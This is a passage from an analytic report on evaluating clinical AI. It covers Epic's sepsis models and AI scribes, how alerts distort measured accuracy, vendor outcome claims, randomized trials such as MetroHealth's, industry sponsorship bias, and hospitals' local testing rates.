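After-hours work is even harder to define. *After-Hours Use of the Electronic Health Record Among Medical and Surgical Specialists* describes two of Epic's measures. "Pajama time" is charting on weekdays before 7 a.m. or after 5:30 p.m., or outside scheduled hours on weekends and holidays. "Time outside scheduled hours" starts 30 minutes after the last appointment and ends 30 minutes before the first.

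A doctor whose last appointment ends at 3 p.m. and who writes notes from 3:30 to 5:30 has two hours of time outside scheduled hours but no pajama time. Another doctor who sees patients until 7 p.m. and finishes the notes by 7:30 has no time outside scheduled hours that evening, but all the charting after 5:30 is pajama time. A vendor could report whichever measure its scribe improved more.

Rule and colleagues reviewed 102 studies based on activity logs, and 40 of those studies used measures calculated by vendors. Researchers and managers had complained that the vendors' definitions were opaque and sometimes changed without notice. But the vendors' measures were more consistent than the researchers' own. Of the 40 studies, 39 shared their definition of active time and their unit, such as minutes per day, with at least one other study. Most researchers who made their own measures invented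 a new definition.

Only eight of the 102 studies tested their measures against another source, and none of the eight compared a vendor's figure for time spent on notes with a trained observer's. Cerner had checked its method by watching 337 clinicians at five health systems, but the results were unpublished at the time of the review.

Direct observation supports some uses of the raw logs. In *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool*, researchers at Sutter Health in California watched 101 visits and compared the times with those in the log. The average differences for check-in, log-in and log-off were a minute or less. This shows that a log can record when a doctor signs in, but measuring how long the doctor worked on a note is much harder. *Exploration of Electronic Health Record Patterns of Emergency Physicians* reports that in emergency departments,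 the log misses time on the trackboard, the screen that lists all current patients.

Clinicians' own estimates are not a reliable substitute. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, Signal showed a saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week, while most clinicians reported saving hours a week outside clinic time. The two figures covered different groups and different kinds of work, so comparing them does not show which was more accurate. An observer could help settle the question, but observation is slow. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, which used an observer, covered nine clinicians and 169 consultations.

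Activity measures give the customer less control than Seismometer does. Vendors have described the main rules behind these measures, but a hospital usually receives only the totals, not the code that calculates them. It can choose among the measures offered, but they may not fit its clinic hours.

A hospital should be able to get the raw records, since every certified EHR in the United States must keep an audit log of who viewed or changed a chart. But one hospital's logs for a year can run to hundreds of gigabytes, and processing them requires skilled staff. *Characterization of Electronic Health Record Use Outside Scheduled Clinic Hours* suggests that researchers use these raw logs to check vendors' figures. A hospital could do the same for a sample of clinicians before relying on a scribe's reported savings.

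### Pooled data and other vendors

Epic can also combine data from many customers, which no single hospital can do. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* used Signal data on 200,081 physicians at 396 organisations to compare specialties across the country, but each organisation could check only its own share of the data against the original logs.

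Epic's customers contribute patient records, without names or other direct identifiers, to a pool called Cosmos. Researchers at those organisations can study the pool within Epic's systems, choosing the outcome and writing the analysis themselves. Epic's own staff also publish studies from it on a website called Epic Research. But an outsider who doubts a result cannot check the pooled data against the patients' charts at hundreds of hospitals.

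Cosmos could still improve the evidence on Epic's models. Epic's published accuracy figures for its sepsis models came from three sites, and a pooled study of Cosmos data could show how much accuracy varies across hundreds of sites. The study's value would depend on who chose the label and whether other researchers could rerun the analysis. If Epic also trained the model on Cosmos, it would need to test it on hospitals whose data had not been used in training.

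Oracle Health also computes its own activity measures, and Microsoft, which sells the scribe used at Stanford, has released an open-source tool for comparing AI models in healthcare. Vendors may soon do more of this work. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) suggests that policymakers consider requiring vendors to set up monitoring after a tool goes into use.

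### When an alert changes the outcome it predicts

Every live dashboard has a further problem, even one that a hospital builds without the vendor's help. Clinicians who see the alerts act on them, and their actions change the outcomes used to judge the model.

Alerts can make a model look more accurate by changing what doctors order. Suppose an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose kidneys are failing for a reason other than sepsis. With those orders and the kidney failure, the patient now meets the Sepsis-3 criteria, and the dashboard records a correct alert.

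It can also make the model look worse. Another patient has an infection that would become sepsis without early treatment. The alert leads to that treatment, so the patient's organs never fail, and the dashboard records the alert as false.

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the model flags 150, including 60 of the 100 with sepsis. Suppose the alerts create 15 extra recorded cases, prevent 20 real ones, or do both.

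| Effect of the alerts | Flagged patients with recorded sepsis | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because the model runs silently | 60 of 150 | 40% | 60% |
| 15 extra recorded cases | 75 of 150 | 50% | 65% |
| 20 cases prevented | 40 of 150 | 27% | 50% |
| Both | 55 of 150 | 37% | 58% |

The model gives every patient the same score in all four rows. In the last row the two errors nearly cancel out, but a hospital could not tell that from the dashboard.

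Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated the effect of prevention. They kept the model's accuracy constant while varying how often an alert led to treatment and how often treatment worked. The more successful the alerts were, the worse the model appeared. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity fell about 40% below its true value and measured PPV about 65% below. A hospital that trusted those figures might switch off a tool that was helping its patients.

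The bias can also change over time. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) discusses TREWS, a sepsis warning system, where clinicians' earlier experience with the system affected how likely they were to use its alerts. If doctors start to trust an alert and act on it more often, the accuracy shown on the dashboard can drift even if the model stays the same.

Steady accuracy isn't always reassuring either. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will die soon, so doctors withhold a treatment that would have helped. The patient dies and the prediction looks correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients in this way while its measured accuracy holds steady, and that a fall in accuracy after launch may be a sign that the model is helping patients.

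The few published results from live sepsis models are therefore hard to interpret. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a systematic review, found that about two-thirds of studies of models in use did not report live accuracy. Of the three that did, one reported an improvement and two reported marked declines. Without knowing how the alerts had changed treatment, a reader cannot tell whether the models had got better or worse.

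Ansari and colleagues propose a correction. It needs an estimate of how much the use of the model changed the share of patients who had the outcome:

corrected PPV = observed PPV − (change in outcome rate ÷ share of patients flagged)

In the example with 20 prevented cases, the change is −20 in 1,000, or −0.02, and the share flagged is 0.15. The corrected PPV is 0.27 + 0.02 ÷ 0.15, or about 40%, the true value. To estimate the change, the evaluator multiplies the effect of treatment by the share of patients treated, before and after launch, and subtracts the earlier result from the later one. If treatment lowers the risk by 40 percentage points among treated patients, and the share treated rises from 10% to 15%, the change is (−0.4 × 0.15) − (−0.4 × 0.10), or −0.02.

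The correction worked well in the simulations, but it would be hard to use for Epic's sepsis models. It assumes one prediction per patient, whereas Epic's models produce a new score about every 15 minutes. It also assumes that clinicians respond only to alerts, although they can often see the score in a patient list. Finally, the evaluator must know how well treatment prevents the outcome. Under Sepsis-3, a patient who never gets antibiotics cannot count as a case, so hospital records cannot be used to compare treated and untreated patients fairly.

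The correction also requires the evaluator to choose an estimate of how many cases the tool prevented. If that estimate were 40 instead of 20, the corrected PPV would be 53% instead of 40%. A vendor whose dashboard showed disappointing results could argue that its tool was preventing sepsis. That might be true, but no one could confirm it from the dashboard alone.

Outcomes such as deaths are also hard to interpret on their own. They may improve because of the season or a new treatment, or stay the same because staff ignore an accurate alert.

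A more direct solution is to withhold a random share of alerts and see what happens to those patients. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) tested this in a simulation of alerts that advise doctors against ordering unnecessary laboratory tests. If a doctor follows the advice, there is no test result to compare with the prediction. The analysis therefore gave more weight to patients whose alerts were withheld. If a hospital withholds one alert in ten, each of those patients counts as ten.

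With 150 flagged patients, a hospital that withheld one alert in ten would have only 15 patients to learn from. If six of them had sepsis, the estimated PPV would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 68%. A small hospital might need years to get a useful estimate. Ansari and colleagues also point out that withholding alerts becomes harder to justify once clinicians rely on them, because patients without an alert may get worse care. The best time for such a test is therefore before the alert becomes part of normal care.

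## From accuracy to claimed benefit

A hospital buys a sepsis model so that fewer patients will die or wait too long for antibiotics, but neither AUROC nor PPV measures these outcomes. Even with an accurate model, an alert helps a patient only if it is correct, reaches someone who did not already suspect sepsis, and leads that person to start a treatment that works better when given early.

Suppose a hospital has no sepsis model, and 20 of every 100 patients with sepsis die. It then installs a model that flags 60 of the 100. Doctors are already treating 30 of those 60. Staff act on the alert in time for 20 of the others, and the earlier treatment saves one of them. Deaths fall from 20 to 19. A trial would need about 25,000 patients with sepsis in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

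Direct evidence of benefit is rare for medical AI in general. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) sorts studies of imaging software on a six-level scale. Levels 1 and 2 cover whether the software works and how accurate it is by itself. Level 3 covers whether it changes a doctor's diagnosis, level 4 whether it changes treatment, level 5 whether patients do better, and level 6 its costs and benefits to society. Nearly all the tests of Epic's sepsis models described so far are at level 2. According to HealthDay (2026), a team led by Rawan Abulibdeh of the University of Toronto found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three of 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorized.

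### Epic's claims of fewer deaths

In July 2021, a month after the Michigan study appeared, Epic defended its sepsis model by citing patient outcomes. *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes a company spokesperson as saying that Prisma Health had seen a 22% reduction in sepsis mortality after using the model, and that Yale had found a 7% reduction in deaths from sepsis.

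The quoted statement did not include the number of patients, the dates or a comparison group. The percentages are presumably relative, so a 22% reduction would mean a fall from, say, 20% to 15.6%.

The Prisma claim has some published support, since the health system's own 2023 paper also reported fewer deaths after the alerts went live. Epic did not say whether its 22% came from the same data. No published study appears to exist for the 7% at Yale.

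Chance alone could produce the 7% fall at an ordinary hospital. If 20% of sepsis patients die, a hospital would need about 6,100 cases in each period for a 7% relative fall to be statistically significant, compared with about 580 for a 22% fall. Neither percentage means much without the number of cases, and even a large number would not show what caused the fall.

### How a death rate can fall when no patient does better

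In *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration*, a talk to hospital staff in Ohio, Tarabichi (2021) said that most of the evidence for sepsis warning systems comes from comparing patients before and after an alert was introduced. He listed several weaknesses in these comparisons. People behave differently when they know someone is watching, as studies of hand-washing have also found. The earlier patients are often a poor comparison group. Sepsis mortality also tends to fall over time even without an alert, perhaps because of new standards of care and perhaps because hospitals diagnose sepsis in more people who are not very ill.

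Overdiagnosis can lower a death rate by itself. Suppose a hospital codes 500 patients a year as having sepsis, and 100 of them die. It then introduces alerts, which lead doctors to consider sepsis more often and to record it in 125 milder cases that they would previously have coded as something else, such as pneumonia or a urinary infection. Five of these patients die, as they would have without the alerts, and the death rate for sepsis falls from 20% (100 of 500) to 16.8% (105 of 625).

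| | Coded sepsis cases | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the alerts | 500 | 100 | 20.0% |
| Extra milder cases | 125 | 5 | 4.0% |
| After the alerts | 625 | 105 | 16.8% |

The hospital could truthfully report a 16% relative reduction in sepsis mortality even though every patient had the same outcome as before. With the same mix of milder cases, adding 48 would produce a 7% reduction and adding 190 would produce a 22% reduction. This does not show that such cases were added at Yale or Prisma. Comparing the number of coded cases and the severity of illness in the two periods could test this.

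Counting deaths among all patients would avoid the problem, because the total includes every patient, whatever their diagnosis. But a real benefit could be hard to detect. If the same hospital has 300 deaths a year from all causes and the alerts prevent 16 of them, the total falls to 284. Random variation between two years could easily be that large.

Slow improvement in care causes a separate error. If sepsis deaths at a hospital were already falling by 4% a year, comparing patients two years apart would show a drop of about 8%, more than the Yale figure. Timing can also mislead, because hospitals are likely to start a sepsis campaign after an unusually bad year, and the next year will probably be better whatever they do.

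Hospitals also rarely introduce an alert alone. They retrain staff, write new order sets and appoint people to respond. If deaths then fall, the model may have caused all, some or none of the decline. Researchers can reduce these problems by also tracking similar hospitals that made no change, but they can address most of them at once by randomly choosing which patients' alerts to display.

### The randomized trial at MetroHealth

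MetroHealth in Cleveland did this with version 1 of Epic's model in its main emergency department in 2019. Yasir Tarabichi, a lung and critical care physician, presented the work. The hospital's planning team did not know whether the alerts would help and worried that they would annoy staff or have harmful side effects. Rushing emergency doctors can lead to wrong diagnoses and unnecessary antibiotics.

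The hospital first ran the model silently for nine months. At a threshold of 5, the model had a sensitivity of 89.5% and a PPV of 27% for death or at least three days in intensive care among patients with suspected infection. The Michigan and Houston studies used different outcomes, so their figures are not comparable with these. Of the alerts, 53.6% came before the patient had received antibiotics, so there was some opportunity to start treatment earlier.

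The last digit of each patient's internal ID then determined whether staff would see the alert. In one group, a flag appeared on the emergency department's trackboard and the system notified a pharmacist. In the other, the system recorded the alert but showed it to nobody. The score triggered alerts by the same rule in both groups, which greatly reduces the coding problem described above.

*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reported results for 598 patients. The table combines these results with figures from Tarabichi's talk. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the alert had no effect.

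| Outcome | Alert hidden (313 patients) | Alert shown (285 patients) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 3.0 hours | 2.3 hours | 0.039 |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, of 28 | 22.5 | 24.1 | 0.011 |
| Median length of stay | 4.0 days | 3.2 days | 0.12 |
| Deaths in hospital | 25 (8.0%) | 13 (4.6%) | 0.086 |
| Deaths within 28 days | 31 (9.9%) | 17 (6.0%) | 0.077 |
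| Return to hospital within 28 days | 96 (30.7%) | 70 (24.6%) | 0.096 |

The alert shortened the time to antibiotics by a median of about 40 minutes. The groups had similar rates of antibiotic use, fluid treatment and *C. difficile* infection, a common complication of antibiotics, so there was no sign that faster treatment had led to overtreatment.

The evidence on deaths is weaker. Hospital deaths differed by 3.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.3 points fewer to 0.4 points more. A real effect of 3.4 points would be very large, but a trial would need about 800 patients in each group to detect it reliably, and this one had about 300. The evidence is stronger for days alive and out of hospital, a measure that combines deaths, length of stay and return visits, all of which moved in the same direction.

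The pharmacists may have been responsible for much of the benefit. After a doctor had ordered antibiotics, patients in the alert group received them in a median of 0.4 hours, compared with 0.7 hours in the other group. A more accurate prediction cannot explain that difference, because the doctor had already decided to treat. The trial tested the flag and the pharmacist together, so it cannot show the effect of either alone.

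The trial has other limits. Anyone who knew the assignment rule could tell a patient's group from their ID, and staff could see who had a flag. The same doctors treated both groups, so better habits may have spread to patients whose alerts were hidden, which would make the measured benefit too small. The trial also covered only four months at one hospital.

Tarabichi stated that Epic's only role was to supply information about the model. He declared research funding and consulting fees from Danaher, a life sciences and diagnostics company. He and his colleagues were not selling the alert, but they had spent two years planning and building it, so they had reason to hope it would work.

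Publicity for the trial varied in accuracy. In *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, an interview with Epic's Emily Barey, Siwicki accurately summarised the study as finding that patients received antibiotics sooner and had better outcomes, without an increase in harmful treatment. The article's introduction also suggested that the system could warn clinicians before symptoms became visible, which the trial had not tested. Case Western Reserve University, where Tarabichi teaches, made the strongest claim, announcing that the system improved survival and shortened hospital stays, although neither difference was statistically significant on its own.

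The model that had failed as an early warning at Michigan seems to have helped patients at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Both findings can be true because the Michigan researchers tested whether the score could identify sepsis before doctors treated it, while MetroHealth tested whether showing the score to an organised team would speed up care. A hospital that shows the same score to busy staff without assigning anyone to respond should not expect MetroHealth's result.

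### Early lung cancers at one hospital

According to TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*, Epic said at the HIMSS health technology conference in March 2026 that its AI had led to a 69% early detection rate for lung cancer at The Christ Hospital in Cincinnati, compared with a national average of 46%.

The tool behind the claim reads written chest X-ray reports. When a radiologist mentions an unexpected finding that needs follow-up, the software adds the finding to the patient's record and schedules an appointment. This is a sensible use of AI, because patients can be harmed when nobody follows up on a recommendation buried in a report.

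The two percentages do not show how much the tool helped. A hospital with an active screening programme or healthier patients might have found 65% of its lung cancers early before it installed any AI. The relevant comparison is with The Christ Hospital's own earlier rate or, better, with similar hospitals over the same period. Epic's published account gives neither figure and does not define "early".

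The share of lung cancers diagnosed early can also rise without any fall in the number of advanced cancers. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 lung cancers a year, 46 of them early. If better follow-up catches 23 of the other 54 before they advance, the early share rises to 69%. The share would also reach 69% if the hospital found 74 more early cancers and still had 54 advanced ones (120 of 174).

Finding 74 extra cancers would be extraordinary, but a smaller number would still raise the percentage. Some of the extra cancers might have grown too slowly ever to harm the patient. A fall in the number of advanced cancers among the people the hospital serves would be much better evidence that the follow-up was helping, and a fall in lung cancer deaths would be better still.

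### Minutes saved by AI scribes

Working time is easier to study than deaths, because every clinician in a trial supplies data every day. Epic released its own AI scribe in February 2026, having developed it with Group Health Cooperative of South Central Wisconsin. *Health systems explore Epic's AI scribe*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the cooperative, the first organisation to use the tool, saw early savings of up to 60 minutes a day per clinician.

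"Up to" describes the largest saving, so the claim would be accurate even if one clinician saved an hour and the others saved nothing. The report doesn't give an average, the number of clinicians or a comparison group.

Randomized trials of other companies' scribes have found much smaller average savings. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles assigned 238 physicians to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use Nabla's scribe, or work as usual for two months. Compared with physicians who worked as usual, those using Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). The 1.7% reduction with DAX could easily have been chance.

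Nabla saved doctors 23 seconds a note, according to EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study*. At that rate, a doctor who writes 20 notes a day would save less than eight minutes. The physicians in the trial used the tools in only about a third of their visits, so they may have saved more time per note when they did use one. The trial's overall figure is still the better guide for a hospital deciding whether to buy licences for all its doctors, since many of them will use the tool only some of the time.

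A trial of the Abridge scribe with 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin found a larger time saving. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone eventually gets the tool, but chance decides who starts first, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. Haimovich and Fazel (2026), in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, report a saving of 0.36 hours a day on notes, or about 22 minutes (95% confidence interval 10 to 33).

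The reduction in work outside clinic hours was no longer statistically significant when Afshar and Baumann (2026) removed the top 3% of observations. They explain in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* that converting the log data to a standard eight-hour day had created some extreme values. The time saved on notes barely changed in a similar check. Abridge did not fund the trial, and the health system bought its Abridge licences in the ordinary way.

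The Wisconsin team pointed out that the vendor can change the scribe at any time without telling the hospital, so the tool in week 15 may not be the one that clinicians used in week 2. Any trial of such a product will have this problem. The researchers watched for sudden changes in the daily data, but a published result still applies only to the versions that were running during the trial.

Haimovich and Fazel describe a much larger study, without random assignment, that found savings between those of the two trials. At five academic centres, it followed 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes and 6,772 who did not. The researchers measured how much each group's working time changed and subtracted one change from the other, which removes trends that affected everybody. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time. They also saw about one more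 patient every two weeks, and their time in the record outside scheduled hours did not clearly change. Most adopters had volunteered, so they may have differed from their colleagues in ways the subtraction could not remove.

| Scribe and setting | Design | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| Epic, Group Health Cooperative | Not stated | Up to 60 minutes a day |
| Abridge, Wisconsin | Randomized, 66 clinicians | 22 minutes a day on notes |
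| Nabla, UCLA | Randomized, 238 physicians in three groups | 9.5% of time on notes |
| DAX Copilot, UCLA | Same trial | 1.7%, not significant |
| AI scribes at five academic centres | Adopters against non-adopters | 16 minutes per eight patient hours |

None of these studies tested Epic's scribe, so they do not disprove the 60-minute figure. But they suggest that an average near an hour would be remarkable and would need strong evidence.

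Even the trials may overstate the time saved. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan sepsis study and co-wrote an editorial on the UCLA and Wisconsin trials, put the savings at 7 to 22 minutes a day in a post reproduced by OncoDaily. He warned that some of these figures might be overestimates because the studies relied on data from Epic's Signal tool, whose timing rule can miss time spent reading a draft. Hospitals therefore use Epic's measure to judge its competitors' scribes as well as its own.

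Trials that compare two scribes only with each other can show which saves more time, but not how much time either saves overall. In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) had 160 clinicians at Duke try two products in random order, with no group working without a scribe. One product saved about three minutes a day more on notes than the other.

Choosing which users to count can also inflate a result. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reported savings of 13.6 minutes a day in a pilot, but that analysis included only the 45 of 79 participants who were high users of the scribe. People who find a tool useful tend to use it more, so the average saving for everyone given the tool was probably lower.

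Burnout is a partial exception to the pattern of shrinking effects. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a before-and-after study of 263 clinicians, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% in 30 days. The study had no control group, so the drop could have come from enthusiasm for something new. But the Wisconsin trial also found a reduction, and the UCLA trial found signs of one.

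At UCLA, even the physicians using DAX, who saved no measurable time, reported less exhaustion. A senior author on the five-centre study, quoted by Mass General Brigham, said the modest time savings were unlikely to explain all of the change in burnout. Scribes may make the work less tiring without making it much shorter, for instance by letting doctors look at the patient instead of the screen. But everyone in these trials knew who had a scribe, and people who hope a tool will help them may report feeling better.

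Singh warned that hospitals expecting to recover the cost of AI scribes through extra visits might be disappointed. A study of more than 198,000 emergency encounters, summarised by Mass General Brigham (2026), found that AI scribes saved 1.6 minutes per note and human scribes saved 3.3, but neither raised the number of patients seen per hour. Afshar and Baumann report savings from a different source at Wisconsin, where the number of clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, which cut costs by $4.4 million.

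Nabla's *NEJM AI Trial Reports Efficiency Gains for Physicians* (2025) promoted the UCLA trial result that favoured its product. The headline is true and the trial was independent, but a company whose product had shown no significant saving would have had little reason to publicise that result. Buyers who learn about trials from vendors will therefore mostly hear about the successes.

### Does the seller's involvement change the result?

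Epic claims larger benefits than most of the controlled studies found, but its claims and those studies concern different products, hospitals and outcomes. To learn how a seller's involvement affects results, researchers need to compare many studies with and without it, which they have done mostly for drugs.

The standard reference is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers about drug and medical device studies. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report favourable results for its product (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 of 100 independent studies reported favourable results, about 76 of 100 sponsored ones would.

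Sponsored studies were no worse on most of the standard checks for bias, and they did better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who received which treatment), so poor technique does not seem to be the reason. Cochrane's reviewers concluded that the standard checks were missing an industry bias. Sponsors can choose a weak comparison treatment or an outcome on which their product does well, and the study can still follow its plan perfectly. The choice of label or time window in a sepsis evaluation can favor a product in the same way.

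Another explanation is that companies pay for studies of products they already expect to succeed. Cochrane's review cannot rule this out because the studies it compared differed in more than their funding. Its reviewers rated the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. A project called COMFIT, described at the Peer Review Congress, has since assembled a larger database designed to reduce such problems.

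Cochrane found that written conclusions agreed with the results less often in sponsored studies, at 0.83 times the rate in other studies. This finding is harder to explain by sponsors choosing promising products to study. A buyer can easily guard against conclusions that don't match the results by reading the tables before the summary.

The size of the seller's role may matter. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials (92%) funded by industry alone, compared with 85 of 106 (80%) funded by industry and others. The share was 93% when only industry staff had analysed the data and 87% for other trials, a difference that could be due to chance. All these trials were heavily cited, and trials with disappointing results may attract fewer citations.

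Trial authors' own financial interests are also associated with positive results. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols, cites a study of 190 randomized trials in which trials whose authors declared conflicts of interest had more positive results than those without.

For commercial AI, researchers have mainly counted how many studies are independent. Antonissen and colleagues examined 173 radiology products certified for sale in Europe. Of 421 papers in their 2023 update, 188 (45%) had no tie to the vendor through authors, funding or disclosures, down from 49% in the 2020 count, though the fall could be chance. A third of the products had no peer-reviewed evidence, down from almost two-thirds in 2020.

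The most recent count, *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2026), covers only products that analyse lung nodules, small spots on a scan that may be cancer. It found 60 studies of 16 products, and again 45% of the studies were independent. None measured whether patients did better, and only one looked at whether the software changed their treatment.

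In eye imaging, 38% of studies were independent, and the most common tie to the manufacturer among the rest was authorship. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that people affiliated with the manufacturer co-wrote 80 of the 131 studies, while the manufacturer directly funded 14. A buyer who checked only the funding statements would have missed most of these ties.

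These counts show how much of the evidence comes from sellers, but not whether sellers get better results than other researchers. No published study seems to have made that comparison for clinical AI as a whole. The closest evidence is about selective reporting. *Discrepancies in reported results between trial registries and journal articles* (EASE, 2025) summarises an analysis that compared published clinical AI studies with their trial registry entries and found selective reporting in 53.6% of cases. The analysis also suggested that the papers understated harmful events. Selective reporting is therefore common in the field, but the figure combines academic and commercial work, so the share due to vendors is unknown.

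For hospital software, the best evidence is still the 2013 analysis by Roshanov and colleagues, in which trials run by a system's own developers had much higher odds of showing a benefit. It supports the same suspicion as Cochrane's review, but it counted all developers, including those with nothing to sell.

### Sepsis products tested by people with a stake

Other sepsis tools show how much a study's design matters when the developer takes part. Dascena, which developed the sepsis algorithm InSight, first tested it on past records. A clinical trial followed, with Dascena employees among its authors. *Transforming sepsis management* reports that in this trial, InSight was associated with earlier sepsis detection and shorter intensive care stays than usual care.

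Dascena's InSight trial had a comparison group treated over the same period, which the Prisma and Yale results cited by Epic did not. The company's involvement is still a reason to want a second trial by others, but the trial remains a controlled comparison rather than a before-and-after one. A hospital that ignored it because of who wrote it, yet accepted an uncontrolled result from another hospital, would give too much weight to authorship and too little to study design.

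The Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS) was evaluated in a larger study, but with a weaker comparison. Suchi Saria, who led the Johns Hopkins University group that developed TREWS, founded Bayesian Health, which sells it. The study followed about 590,000 patients at five hospitals. Patients whose doctors confirmed a TREWS alert within three hours received treatment sooner and were less likely to die than those whose doctors took longer.

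Every patient in the comparison was monitored by TREWS, so the study measured the effect of responding quickly to an alert, not the effect of having the system. Patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly may also have had other advantages. On a crowded night, doctors are slower to confirm alerts and to do everything else. Doctors also take longer to confirm alerts for patients with unusual symptoms, because the diagnosis is less obvious, and these patients may be more likely to die regardless of the software. The researchers could adjust only for recorded differences between patients, and the record does not include everything a doctor sees.

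*Transforming sepsis management* notes two further criticisms, that the analysis left out false detections and that it left out patients who had received antibiotics before the alert. Both exclusions are reasonable for studying how a prompt response affects patients with sepsis who still need treatment. But they make the result a poor guide to what a hospital would gain overall, because its staff would also have to deal with false alerts, and a PPV of about 27% means nearly three of those for each correct one.

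The same review describes TREWS as having demonstrated a mortality benefit, although it warns earlier that the lack of a control group limits any causal claim. It also gives two AUROCs for the system, 0.97 from the developers' internal data and 0.88 from use in hospitals. A buyer who saw only the 0.97 figure and the mortality claim would overestimate the system, even though both come from published research.

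## Why hospitals seldom check

A hospital's records contain a model's scores and what later happened to the patients, so the hospital could test the vendor's figures itself. Most American hospitals that use predictive AI say they do some testing, but published tests are rare. Patel and colleagues found only 22 outside studies of Epic's models up to August 2025, when hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's sepsis model.

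### How many hospitals test

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues analysed national data from the American Hospital Association's 2023 annual survey in a *Health Affairs* study published in 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that 65% of more than 2,400 hospitals used predictive models. Of the hospitals using them, nearly four in five had models from their EHR developer, and 24% had no others. Only 61% of the hospitals using models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested for bias, where a model works less well for some groups of patients.

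Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test. Nong's team thought this was because building a model and evaluating one take similar skills. Hospitals with higher profit margins and those in larger health systems also tested more.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that testing had become more common by 2024. That year, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in their EHR, and 80% of those had models from the EHR's developer. Among hospitals using predictive AI, the share that had tested all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. The federal brief's headline figure for accuracy, 82%, also counts hospitals that had tested only some or a few models. Another 15% did not know whether they had tested, which seems to leave about 3% that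 said they had tested none.

The table shows the share of users in 2024 that had checked all or most of their models. Critical access hospitals are small, remote hospitals with about 25 beds or fewer.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
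| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Critical access | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Customer of the largest EHR vendor | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Customer of any other EHR vendor | 52% | 45% | 49% |

The widest gap is between independent hospitals and those in systems, and it grew from 2023 to 2024. The share of hospitals testing accuracy rose from 66% to 76% in systems but fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals.

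Hospitals that buy predictive AI from their EHR vendor don't always test less. Customers of Epic, the largest EHR vendor, report the most testing of any vendor's customers, although 90% of those using predictive AI have models from Epic. Epic's customers may be larger and better staffed, and its testing software may also help. The federal figures do not adjust for such differences.

The survey asked hospitals what share of their models they had evaluated using local data, but not who had chosen the label or done the analysis. A hospital that looked at a vendor's dashboard could therefore give the same answer as one that ran a study like Michigan's. Only about half of the hospitals responded, and those that do no testing may have been less likely to respond.

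*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey but also counted hospitals whose models ran outside the EHR. About a third of the hospitals using models had done none of the three kinds of check on most of their models, while 47% had done all three.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports the newest survey figures, for 2025. That year, 69% of hospitals used predictive AI, and 74% of those hospitals got models from their EHR developer. The 69% is not evidence of a decline from the earlier 71%, because the survey had changed its question to include tools outside the EHR. The paper does not cover testing, so the 2024 testing rates are the latest.

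### Staff, skills and enough patients

A local test of a sepsis model needs an analyst who can extract the scores and match them to outcomes, a clinician to help choose the label, and someone who understands the statistics. None of these surveys asked how many hours the work took or what it cost. Two cases described earlier, both at health systems with researchers on staff, give some idea of the time. MetroHealth ran version 1 silently for nine months before its trial, and Mass General Brigham ran version 2 for about six.

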